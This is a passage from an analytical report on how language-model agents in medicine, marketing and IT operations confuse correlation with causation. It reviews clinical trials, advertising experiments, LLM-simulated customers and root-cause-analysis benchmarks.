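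In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool in a randomised trial whose main measure was patients' health. They assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of those in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

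The direction changes for the same kind of reason as in the retention table. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, so each clinic contributed different numbers to the two groups. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the group without it. If clinics differ in how often treatment fails, the difference between the raw totals partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore better, but it doesn't establish a benefit, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

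The tool did improve the notes, in that experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But the trial found no clear difference in antibiotic or malaria prescribing. Better notes may not make patients healthier, or a 14-day trial in which treatment rarely failed may have been too small to detect an improvement. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool used GPT-4o, so neither result measures what a current model would achieve.

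Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red signals and considered 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully or partly in 77% of all 1,000 cases. Thirty-three patients in the trial went to hospital or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports a higher rate of bad advice in a study at 16 Kenyan clinics. Harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no harm to patients.

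### Measuring what happens to patients

Studies like these are rare. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in the conference paper *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that developers train and test medical models mostly on what people write about treatments. The only general medical models they found that learned from treatments paired with patients' later outcomes were built solely from health records and do not use language. In a collection of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 nominally concerned treatment, and 702 of those used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment with real outcomes.

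Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of whether a model is right. In OpenAI's HealthBench test, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether 5,105 answers were factually accurate. Kaul and Khurshid show that the pattern of agreement is equally consistent with GPT-4.1 being right every time and being right only 66% of the time. A model also gets no credit for identifying where experts have mistaken a correlation for an effect if the test treats expert opinion as the truth.

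Kaul and Khurshid recommend training more on long-term patient records and testing whether models can predict the results of randomised trials. Those records contain all the confounding described above, so a model could learn from them that intensive care kills patients. Testing against trial results would reveal this mistake, so it should come first. They acknowledge that many records are not ready for large-scale training and that trials also have flaws, such as excluding many kinds of patient.

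One example from Kaul and Khurshid shows what a causal mistake might look like in practice. An 87-year-old woman was taking diltiazem for her heart. It caused swelling, and the furosemide she took for the swelling worsened her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published sources, it recommended more furosemide. Swelling often accompanies heart failure, and more furosemide is then a standard response, but diltiazem caused this woman's swelling. The advice came after she had been treated and affected nobody. Nobody tested whether OpenEvidence would have answered differently if told the cause of the swelling.

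None of these studies documents patient harm traced to a language model following a spurious association. The closest case from a system in actual use is a widely used algorithm, described by Zhang and Coston, that was not a language model. It chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Spending reflected need differently for Black and White patients, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

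The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because the field studies were not designed to find such cases. Reviewers recorded whether advice was unsafe, but not whether it came from a confounded association, an outdated guideline or a detail missing from the notes. Rerunning the unsafe cases with the relevant causal fact added would help distinguish these causes.

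## Marketing: simulated customers and advertising data

An agent can experiment more freely in marketing than in medicine, because showing half of a website's visitors a different offer is cheap and rarely harms anyone. But most records of past advertising don't come from experiments and tend to make the ads look more effective than they were.

### How advertising records exaggerate

People who click on a search ad often already intend to buy. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments at eBay that measured the returns from its search ads. The returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates, and ads tied to brand names had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine would probably have visited the site anyway, so the ad click doesn't cause the purchase that follows.

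In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer used 663 advertising experiments at Facebook to test whether recording more about each customer removes this bias. They measured each campaign's effect by comparing its randomly chosen test and control groups. Then they set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with people who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user in two ways. Matching compares users who had a similar chance of seeing the ad, and double machine learning also models how likely each user was to respond without the ad. The table shows each method's median estimate of the increase due to the ads.

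| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A campaign that needed a 10% rise in purchases to pay for itself would look worthwhile by the median adjusted estimate but not by the median experimental result.

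Both methods failed because Facebook holds an auction whenever it can show someone an ad, and the auction favours ads that the person is likely to respond to. Facebook doesn't store the auction details an analyst would need to correct for this selection, so Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. An agent that manages one advertiser's campaigns normally has much less information than these researchers had.

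### Changing the price changes the customer

Companies also use language models to stand in for customers. They give a model a persona, such as a 30-year-old man, show it a price or a message, and ask how it would respond. Repeating this at different prices produces a demand curve at little cost. Every simulated customer starts from the same description, so the procedure looks like a randomised experiment.

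Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that an experiment on simulated customers can produce results more like observational data than experimental data. In the version revised in November 2025, they set 11 prices for each of 40 grocery products, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans. As prices rose, people's demand fell, but simulated demand first rose and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the zero price.

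Before simulating any purchases, the researchers had asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt. At higher prices, it assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that competing products cost more, and that the product would keep for longer. These guesses are sensible for ordinary shops, where the price of a soft drink is a clue to the kind of shop selling it. But an experiment changes only the price. The researchers wanted P(buy | do(price)), but the prompt could equally be read as a request for P(buy | price).

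Adding some detail to the prompt made the simulations more accurate, but adding more could make them less accurate. Demographic traits improved the demand curve. When the researchers also fixed the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt had made it seem important. In another test, the error fell with the first few personal traits and then rose as the researchers added more.

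Telling the model about the experiment worked better. A new prompt stated that the price was random, gave its range, and stated that each customer saw only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model tested, by 1% to more than 60%. The prompt also instructed the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour instead of as the customer, so the change of role may explain part of the improvement.

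The revised paper also reports fine-tuning on the human answers and testing on product categories left out of training. The table shows the average error in the probability of buying.

| GPT-4o-mini | Test prompt hides the experiment | Test prompt reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey data, experiment hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey data, experiment revealed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
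| Survey and Amazon data, experiment hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon data, experiment revealed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

An error of 0.532 is worse than answering 50% every time, which can never be off by more than 0.5. The Amazon data record what people bought but not what they decided against, so they are a poor guide to the effect of price. Adding them nearly doubled the error of a model that had no information about which data came from an experiment. Providing that information at test time removed all of the added error, which suggests that the model had learned the right relationship but couldn't identify when to use it. However, the survey measured what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy.

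### User drift

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes the problem more generally and calls it user drift. Its example is a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The first coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the second in general ones. To continue each conversation plausibly, the model may write as a serious athlete in the first and as someone less active in the second. If the second coach gets better ratings, that may be because the model has switched to simulating a man who is easier to please.

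Let L be what the persona specifies, X everything about the person, A the treatment and Y the response. For treatment a, a randomised experiment measures

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX

The integral averages the response over all the kinds of people who fit the persona. Random assignment keeps the mix of people, P(X | L), the same for every treatment. A simulation instead produces

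E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX

The mix of simulated customers then depends on the treatment, because the model uses the message as evidence about who received it. Self-delusion is a similar error, in which an imitator uses its own action as evidence of what the expert knew.

Suppose a shop tests two adverts for running shoes, one plain and one technical, on 30-year-old men, half of whom are keen runners.

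| | Buys after plain advert | Buys after technical advert | Share of simulated men, plain | Share of simulated men, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen runners | 60% | 55% | 30% | 70% |
| Casual runners | 20% | 15% | 70% | 30% |

In a real experiment, 40% would buy after the plain advert and 35% after the technical one. In the simulation, the figures are 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% for the plain advert and 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 15% = 43% for the technical one. An agent that relied on the simulation would choose the worse advert, because drift adds 16 points to the technical advert's true effect of −5 and makes it appear 11 points better.

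To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, which are facts about a person that depend on the same hidden traits but that the treatment can't change. An advert can't change whether someone has ever run a marathon. If 60% of keen runners and 10% of casual ones have, then 25% of the simulated men will say yes after the plain advert and 45% after the technical one. The total variation distance measures the gap between the two sets of answers:

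TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

Here it is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. Without drift it would be zero, apart from chance differences between samples.

The remedy is to specify more of the persona before the treatment. After each treatment, the researchers ask the simulated person for more details, such as income or reading habits. They pick one set of answers at random from both conditions combined, add it to the persona, and restart both conversations. They repeat this until the distance is small enough. In the shoe example, drawing equally from the two conditions gives 50% keen runners, and each man now keeps his habits whichever advert he sees. If the model follows the new persona, the simulation will show the 5-point loss.

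### Drift in six models

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In a survey, simulated Americans read a statement for or against prioritising border security and then gave their view on reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, a recommender praised or criticised a book or a film, and simulated users rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The controls included race, citizenship and political party.

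Drift appeared in all three settings, though its size varied between models. Among Google's Gemma models, the remedy worked best on Gemma-4-31B, clearly reducing drift for both books and films. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the survey but hardly at all with films. Both versions of Qwen3 improved clearly with films, and Gemini 3 Flash with books. The remedy made little difference to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in conversations. That model also often refused to answer the control questions in some settings, which can hide drift.

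In the survey, adding details about region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models, whereas adding religion and questions about the topic itself reduced it. This fits Gui and Toubia's finding that a longer persona isn't always better.

The researchers suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be in a given conversation. The film results support this, but Gemma-3-4B's large drift in the survey does not. The study had no human participants to compare with, so an estimate that stops changing may still be wrong. Some of the survey's controls were opinions on subjects such as climate change and gun violence, and a persuasive political statement might shift those opinions a little in real people too.

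### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Simulated customers can give realistic answers and still get the effect of a message wrong, so a company needs to check more than whether the answers look real. Suppose real customers rate a product 50 before they see a message and 52 after. A simulation that gives 60 and 62 gets the two-point increase right, although its ratings are too high, while one that gives 51 and 51 has more accurate ratings but shows no increase.

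Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how accurately language models predicted people's answers and the treatment effects in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 messages and exercises meant to change climate beliefs, support for climate policy and environmental action. Three small, older language models simulated each participant. On a 100-point scale, their answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, close to the 23 to 24 points for two regression models fitted to human data. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regression models' error.

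Choosing prompts by realism made this worse. The most realistic prompt, which included answers from similar people, raised the error in the treatment effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which told the models to reason from a psychological theory of how values lead to action, lowered the error in 8 of the 9 combinations, but a developer who looked only at realism would often have rejected it.

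Li and Ji suspect that the models infer behaviour from attitudes. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the psychological prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave better effect estimates. Telling the model to treat belief and action as less closely linked helped with one of three messages and made no consistent difference overall.

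### When predictions match experiments

Simulations have done better in other comparisons. Gui and Toubia cite a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects but were systematically too large. A model that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation, so such predictions can help a company decide which message to test first but not whether the message will pay for itself. In a 2025 study by Toubia and colleagues, simulations of 11 behavioural economics experiments reproduced only about half of the effects.

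These simulations also hid the experiment from the model, so hiding it doesn't always ruin the result. One plausible explanation is that a model can infer more about the situation from some treatments than from others. It can infer a lot about a shop and its competitors from a price, but little about who is reading a paragraph that researchers show to a survey panel. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

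Training on experimental results is more reliable. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a random forest on 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta to predict the effect of campaigns that had no control group. Its inputs included last-click conversions, the sales that advertisers credit to the last ad a customer clicked. On campaigns held out from training, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in sales caused per advertising dollar, compared with 19% for last-click conversions alone. Decisions to continue or stop a campaign based on these predictions would have differed from those based on experiments in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for decisions based on last-click conversions.

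A confounded number can predict an effect well if a model learns from experiments how the two are related and that relationship stays the same. When the model learned from only 50 experiments, its predictions explained 37% of the variation. For advertisers absent from the training data, the predictions explained 72%, and accuracy fell by 25 points when the model had to predict travel campaigns without having seen any. An agent could reasonably use such a model to decide which campaigns to stop. But if it bought more clicks just to raise the predicted effect, it would be acting on a correlation.

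### Agents that sell and bid

Some companies have tested marketing agents in randomised trials. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent built by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training compared pairs of sellers' replies at similar points in a conversation and favoured replies followed by progress, such as a booking, over replies followed by the customer leaving. That signal is correlational. Sellers may offer to take an order because the buyer already sounds ready, and matching the conversations removes this bias only if the text shows how ready the buyer was.

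The trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026 and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo (which received most of them), an agent based on GPT-5.2, or no agent. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent. These figures imply that revenue per visitor was about 6% lower with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94), though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no loss.

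The 16.9% increase in total revenue is hard to reconcile with the other results. Only 8% of visitors wrote to either agent, and the two agents looked identical until someone did. Among those who wrote, 21.6% more bought with Javo. For those extra purchases alone to explain the increase, this 8% of visitors would have to bring in about 78% of all revenue. Another possible explanation is that Javo sold them much larger orders. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review, so a replication by someone else would be valuable.

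A randomised trial like this can show that an agent works, even if the agent learned from correlations, because it measures the effect of the whole policy. It doesn't show which of the agent's habits helped. Javo proposed a concrete next step in 88% of conversations and the GPT-5.2 agent in 68%, but this may not have contributed to the extra sales. Turning the habit off in a random half of the conversations would show whether it affects sales.

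*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for confounding. It describes a system that bids for advertising space at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company. Every hour, GPT-4o sets limits on the bids, using notes on similar past situations. Every two minutes, a reinforcement learning program chooses which of several bidding programs to use. A bidding program that earlier systems chose mostly in good conditions will look better than it is. The researchers correct for this by estimating what each program would have earned in all the recorded conditions, using both predicted rewards and the chance that each program was chosen.

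In a simulated market, removing the correction lowered the score from 338.2 to 321.6. Replacing it with the raw average of each program's past results gave 316.8, so using the uncorrected record was no better than using none. But the correction applies only to the choice between bidding programs. The researchers didn't test whether the notes that GPT-4o reads are confounded.

In a live test on 4,982 campaigns, the full system produced conversions worth 8.1% more than the existing system did. Part of that gain may have come from other advertisers, since campaigns in the test could outbid the campaigns they were compared with. *LACRM* (2026), which uses a language model to identify which advertisers compete with each other, describes a design that reduces this problem by randomly assigning 200 clusters of advertisers instead of individual advertisers.

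None of these trials tests whether a language model agent follows spurious associations, and none covers an agent that sets prices. A company could run such a test with an agent that divides a budget between campaigns. The agent would see last-click figures for every campaign and experimental results for a random half of them. If its budgets differed between the two halves, the better causal information would have changed its choices. The company could estimate how much the worse choices cost by comparing customers who saw ads with a randomly chosen group who saw none.

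## Operations: finding and fixing faults in computer systems

An agent that looks after computer systems usually works backwards from an effect to its cause, whereas a marketing agent tries to cause something, such as a sale. When customers see errors, the agent must find the fault that produces them, which engineers call root-cause analysis. There is plenty of data for this, but most of it describes symptoms.

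A large website consists of many separate programs, called services, which send each other requests. When a database slows down, the services that query it have to wait, and so do the services that depend on those. Soon many measurements look abnormal, and they correlate with the outage and with each other because one fault caused them all. The largest change is often several steps from the fault, where the delays have added up. Faults can also spread between services that never contact each other but share a machine.

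### A restart that works every time

Suppose a shop's checkout service has 200 workers, each handling one order at a time. For every order, the worker sends a request to a login service to identify the customer. After a faulty update, the login service leaves two requests a minute unanswered, and the workers that sent them wait forever. After 100 minutes checkout has no free workers, so every order fails and checkout has the worst error rate in the company. The login service still answers thousands of other requests a minute, so its metrics barely change.

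When an agent restarts checkout, all 200 workers are free again and the errors stop, but the errors return 100 minutes later. The agent's notes will soon list a dozen incidents in which restarting checkout ended the errors within a minute. Restarting does stop the errors for the next hour, and a randomised experiment that measured errors ten minutes after a restart would show the same effect. But to prevent the next outage, the agent has to undo the login update.

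Engineers often restart a service to get customers buying again while they look for the fault, so restarting isn't always a mistake. The agent acts on a correlation if it concludes from checkout's errors that checkout is broken, closes the incident, and would have undone the update if it had known about the unanswered requests.

### OpenRCA and its scores

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 335 failures in a telecom database, a bank and an online market. The agent gets 68 GB of records: metrics (measurements over time, such as processor use), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of individual requests as they pass from service to service). For each question, the agent is given a half-hour window and must identify some or all of three things: the component where the failure began, the time it began, and the reason. The agent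 sees a list of possible components and reasons, and scores a point only if everything it was asked for is right.

The best agent at launch, which used Claude 3.5 to write and run code that searched the records, solved 11.34% of cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) tested the same agent design with GPT-5.2, and its results for the separate systems add up to 74 of 335 cases, or 22%. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date too.

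Some of the difficulty may come from the benchmark. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis*, a critique by a company in the same business, describes cases in which the records don't single out the labelled cause, though Xu and colleagues had three engineers remove failures whose cause they couldn't find in the records. In one part of the market system, Gopal and Krishnan found abnormal readings for the labelled component in 69 of 70 cases, but other components had abnormal readings too.

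Gopal and Krishnan also gave several versions of their own agent the same prepared evidence to find out what it lacked. Deleting an instruction to prefer the component whose readings went wrong first raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 out of 78, and cut the median error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. The instruction relied on causes coming before effects, but they suggest that the first readings in a window are often left over from the previous fault, in which case the instruction made the agent mistake an earlier problem for the cause of the current one. This was a single run, and they report no significance test.

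Adding rules about which patterns indicate which fault helped more. The researchers extracted the rules from diagnosed failures in another deployment of the same system, and with them the agent solved 28 cases instead of 11. The evidence was the same, so better knowledge of the system changed the answers. This comes close to the last condition for acting on a correlation, although some of the rules were about identifying the start time rather than telling causes from symptoms.

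### Right answers without a causal path

An agent can name the right component by luck. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that in most cases in existing test sets, the faulty service also has the most prominent symptom. An agent that always blamed the service with the most prominent symptom would do well on those cases but fail on the checkout example.

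*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks the path from the cause to the symptom. Engineers caused the failures on purpose, so the researchers know which fault started each one and can trace its effects forward instead of guessing backwards from the symptoms. Across 500 cases and 11 models, agents named exactly the right set of causes only 20.7% of the time. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of the answers that were at least partly right (14.5 of the 76 points) had no verified path. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, but in others the agent might have found the fault properly and then described the path badly.

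### What goes wrong during an investigation

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on every OpenRCA case and checked the 1,675 runs for 12 kinds of pitfall. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, analysed 5,000 runs on a rail-booking system, then read all 154 wrong diagnoses that one agent design made with two models. The table lists the failures that matter most here, and a single run could have several of them.

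| Failure | Share of all OpenRCA runs | Share of wrong rail-booking runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Qwen3.5-Plus | Could it be a spurious association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the data a meaning they did not have | 71.2% | – | No |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% | – | No |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | – | Yes |
| Trusted the loudest signal | – | 42.0% / 32.7% | Yes |
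| Confused the two sides of a request | – | 86.0% / 61.5% | Sometimes |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | – | 26.0% / 51.9% | Sometimes |
| Named a kind of cause outside the permitted list | – | 82.0% / 20.2% | No |

As in the retention example, invented readings and incomplete searches are different errors from mistaking correlation for causation. An agent that confuses the two sides of a request can reverse cause and effect, for example by blaming the service that reported an error instead of the one that failed to answer. Without a healthy period for comparison, an agent may blame a service that is always noisy, even though the noise is unrelated to the outage.

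Even the clearest candidates meet only the first two conditions for acting on a correlation, because neither study reran those cases with the missing causal fact supplied. In 70 of the bank tasks, Kim and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4 about common pitfalls, such as accepting the first anomaly as the root cause, but these warnings were general and contained no information about the specific case. The agent acknowledged them in its reasoning but still misread the data.

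The 39.9% figure is also a poor guide to newer models. In the rail-booking study, Sonnet 4.6 was wrong in 10% of cases and Qwen3.5-Plus in 21%. Sonnet 4.6 trusted the loudest signal and gave a wrong answer in about 4% of all its runs, and Qwen3.5-Plus did so in about 7%. These figures can't show how much models have improved, because the two benchmarks differ too much and Kim and colleagues also counted pitfalls in successful runs.

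The weaker model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did worse when the fault was further from the symptom. It found the faulty service 85.5% of the time at two steps away and 57.1% at five. Sonnet 4.6 showed no such decline. Kim and colleagues blame the shared agent design for most failures, because all five of their models often made the two most common mistakes, but they tested only one design. Lu and colleagues' results show that both the design and the model matter. Nine designs with the same model scored between 42.6% and 79.6%, and changing the model in one of the best designs added another 10.8 points.

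One case from Lu and colleagues resembles the checkout example. A disk fault on a storage machine showed up only as slow responses further along. The agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy, and it never looked at the storage machines. When the researchers gave it a summary of the available data and a list of checks, including a comparison with normal operation, it found the faulty disk. These additions raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of model, agent design and benchmark they tried. The additions changed both what the agent looked at and how it reasoned, so the gain doesn't show how many of the original errors were causal.

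Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to test reasoning separately from searching in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They gave six open models a prepared set of alerts and access to a map of how the system's parts depend on each other, and ran 48,000 scenarios. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Answers were at least 45% less likely to be right when the model fixed on one hypothesis too early, repeated itself without progress, chose evidence arbitrarily or ignored later evidence against its view. This is a correlation, and a hard case could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

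The failure closest to this report's subject is blaming a component that only observed a symptom. Runs with this failure were correct more often than runs without it. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three hypotheses. A model with one good hypothesis often added two weak ones, and the run counted as correct if any of the three was right.

Removing the traces often improved the models' answers. Traces record which service contacted which, and the models tended to follow those links and neglect others, such as the link between two services running on the same machine. The models had between 3 and 104 billion parameters and are now old, so the strongest current models may not have this weakness.

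### Tests that frontier models pass

A repair is harder to get right by luck than a diagnosis. *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth) has the agent read a system's logs and edit the faulty source file. A program then tries to reproduce the original failure in the running system, so restarting a service would not pass the test. Three models with reasoning enabled fixed all five incidents, while three without it fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. Five incidents is a very small sample.

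Frontier models can also find the cause of a fault despite misleading symptoms when the evidence is gathered for them. InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* describes a test by Coroot, which sells monitoring software. Coroot delayed the network traffic between a product catalogue and its database, which made the database queries look slow. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the network delay and how to remove it. Coroot's engineer concluded that the reasoning part of the job "is basically solved". The test is weak support for that conclusion because it covered only one fault, and a program had already assembled the prompt of about 9,800 tokens. In OpenRCA, much of the work is choosing which few readings to examine among 523 million lines.

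GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon get perfect scores on *RCA Bench*, a test from another vendor, Edge Delta. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.925 out of 1 on that test but 30% on ITBench-AA, which IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis developed. ITBench-AA covers incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across many machines. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score when the benchmark launched in May, at 47% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because one model's scores can differ this much, a high score on a vendor's benchmark is weak evidence of how an agent would do on another company's systems. The claim that diagnosis is solved rests mostly on vendors' own tests, while the evidence that agents can repair faults includes at least one small test that checks the running system.

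### Reports from operators

*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk by Alex Palcuie, gives the clearest field account of a correlational mistake. Palcuie helps keep Claude running at Anthropic and uses Claude to investigate outages. Claude's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. When they lose this store, they must suddenly reprocess many prompts. Palcuie shows a graph from one such incident, in which requests roughly double at the moment errors appear. Every time, Claude concludes that demand has risen and recommends more servers, when the actual fault is the lost store.

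Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding an explanation to Claude's standing instructions fixes this kind of incident, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others. The case nearly meets all three conditions for acting on a correlation: Claude relies on the association between requests and errors, the lost store is the real problem, and the explanation changes the diagnosis. However, the evidence is one engineer's recollection, and Claude was advising someone who recognised the mistake. Palcuie warns that a new colleague would probably have believed the diagnosis.

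Palcuie also describes an incident in which following correlations worked very well. On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning errors. Claude found that every failing request contained exactly 22 images and that the requests came from about 200 accounts. It then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same period from the same email template, most of them still unused, and concluded that the activity was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug and stopped there. Each time Claude found a shared feature, it ran another query, much as the script in ACED used correlations to choose what to test.

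Neither the benchmarks nor these field accounts document a deployed agent that acted on a symptom without approval and made an outage worse. But in *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's operations agents, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues list the risk that agents amplify a problem or set off further failures. At Google, an agent can't take a group of machines out of service directly. It must send the request to a separate control program, which first checks that enough capacity would remain. This check limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis, whatever the reason for the error.

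Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents, and counts an action as correct only if it exactly matches the verified record of what ended the incident. Once an engineer declares the immediate problem over, a program suggests which actions ended it, and the engineer confirms or corrects the list. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can restore service quickly. But if the engineers in the checkout example had restarted checkout and declared the incident over, the test would count restarting checkout as correct and undoing the login update as wrong.

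## Giving agents experiments and causal-inference software

Developers have two main ways to stop an agent from acting on correlations. They can let it run experiments, so that its evidence comes from interventions, or they can have it leave the estimation to statistical software that adjusts for confounders. Experiments take time and lose customers, and someone has to specify which comparison the software should make.

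### What one trial costs the retention firm

The retention firm could settle its question by flipping a coin for each customer. By convention, such a trial should have at most a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a rise from 70% to 77.5%, the number of customers in each group has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.775 × 0.225) / 0.075² ≈ 536

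The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two groups, and 0.075 is the difference to detect. Stricter versions of the formula give up to about 565 per group, so 550 is a reasonable plan.

The trial would use 1,100 of the firm's 2,000 customers. About 41 of the 550 who got no call would leave when a call would have kept them. That loss is much smaller than the 150 extra customers the firm would lose if it mistakenly stopped all calls instead of calling everyone. But finer questions need far larger trials. To confirm that at-risk customers gain more from a call than safe ones (10 points against 5), the firm would need about 1,970 customers in each of four groups, in total nearly four times as many as it has.

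### A loop that chooses what to ask

An agent with many possible causes to test also has to decide which experiment to run next. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, published in May 2026, gives this job to an ordinary program. In its method, A-CBO, the language model reads a list of correlations and the program does most of the rest:

1. The model proposes several candidate causal graphs, and the program gives each the same probability.
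2. For every pair of variables, the program works out what each graph predicts would happen to the second variable if someone set the first.
3. It picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
4. It asks the model three times whether the second variable would change, and takes the majority answer.
5. It multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted this answer by 0.9 and of each other graph by 0.1, then rescales. It stops when it is nearly certain of one graph, or after 20 rounds.

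If eight graphs are equally likely and answers are always correct, a question that splits the graphs four against four yields one bit of information. A question that singles out one graph yields only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer usually rules out only that graph. If answers are correct only 90% of the time, an answer predicted by four of the graphs raises the probability of each from 12.5% to 22.5% and lowers the probability of each of the others to 2.5%.

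The weakness is in the fourth step. A-CBO's "interventions" are questions to the model, which answers them from the correlations it has already read. Nobody changes anything in a real system, so no new evidence enters the loop. The loop can help the model deduce what the correlations imply, but where they leave the direction of an arrow open, the model can only guess. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that once a model's opinions enter the search for a graph, a link in the result may come from common belief, the wording of the prompt or a hallucination instead of the data.

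Most models settled on a graph within 8 to 12 rounds, whatever the number of variables. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* also gives a formula for the number of rounds needed. With eight candidate graphs and 10% wrong answers, the formula gives a single round, but one yes-or-no answer can't generally identify one graph out of eight. The proof doesn't account for questions that separate the true graph from only some of the other candidates.

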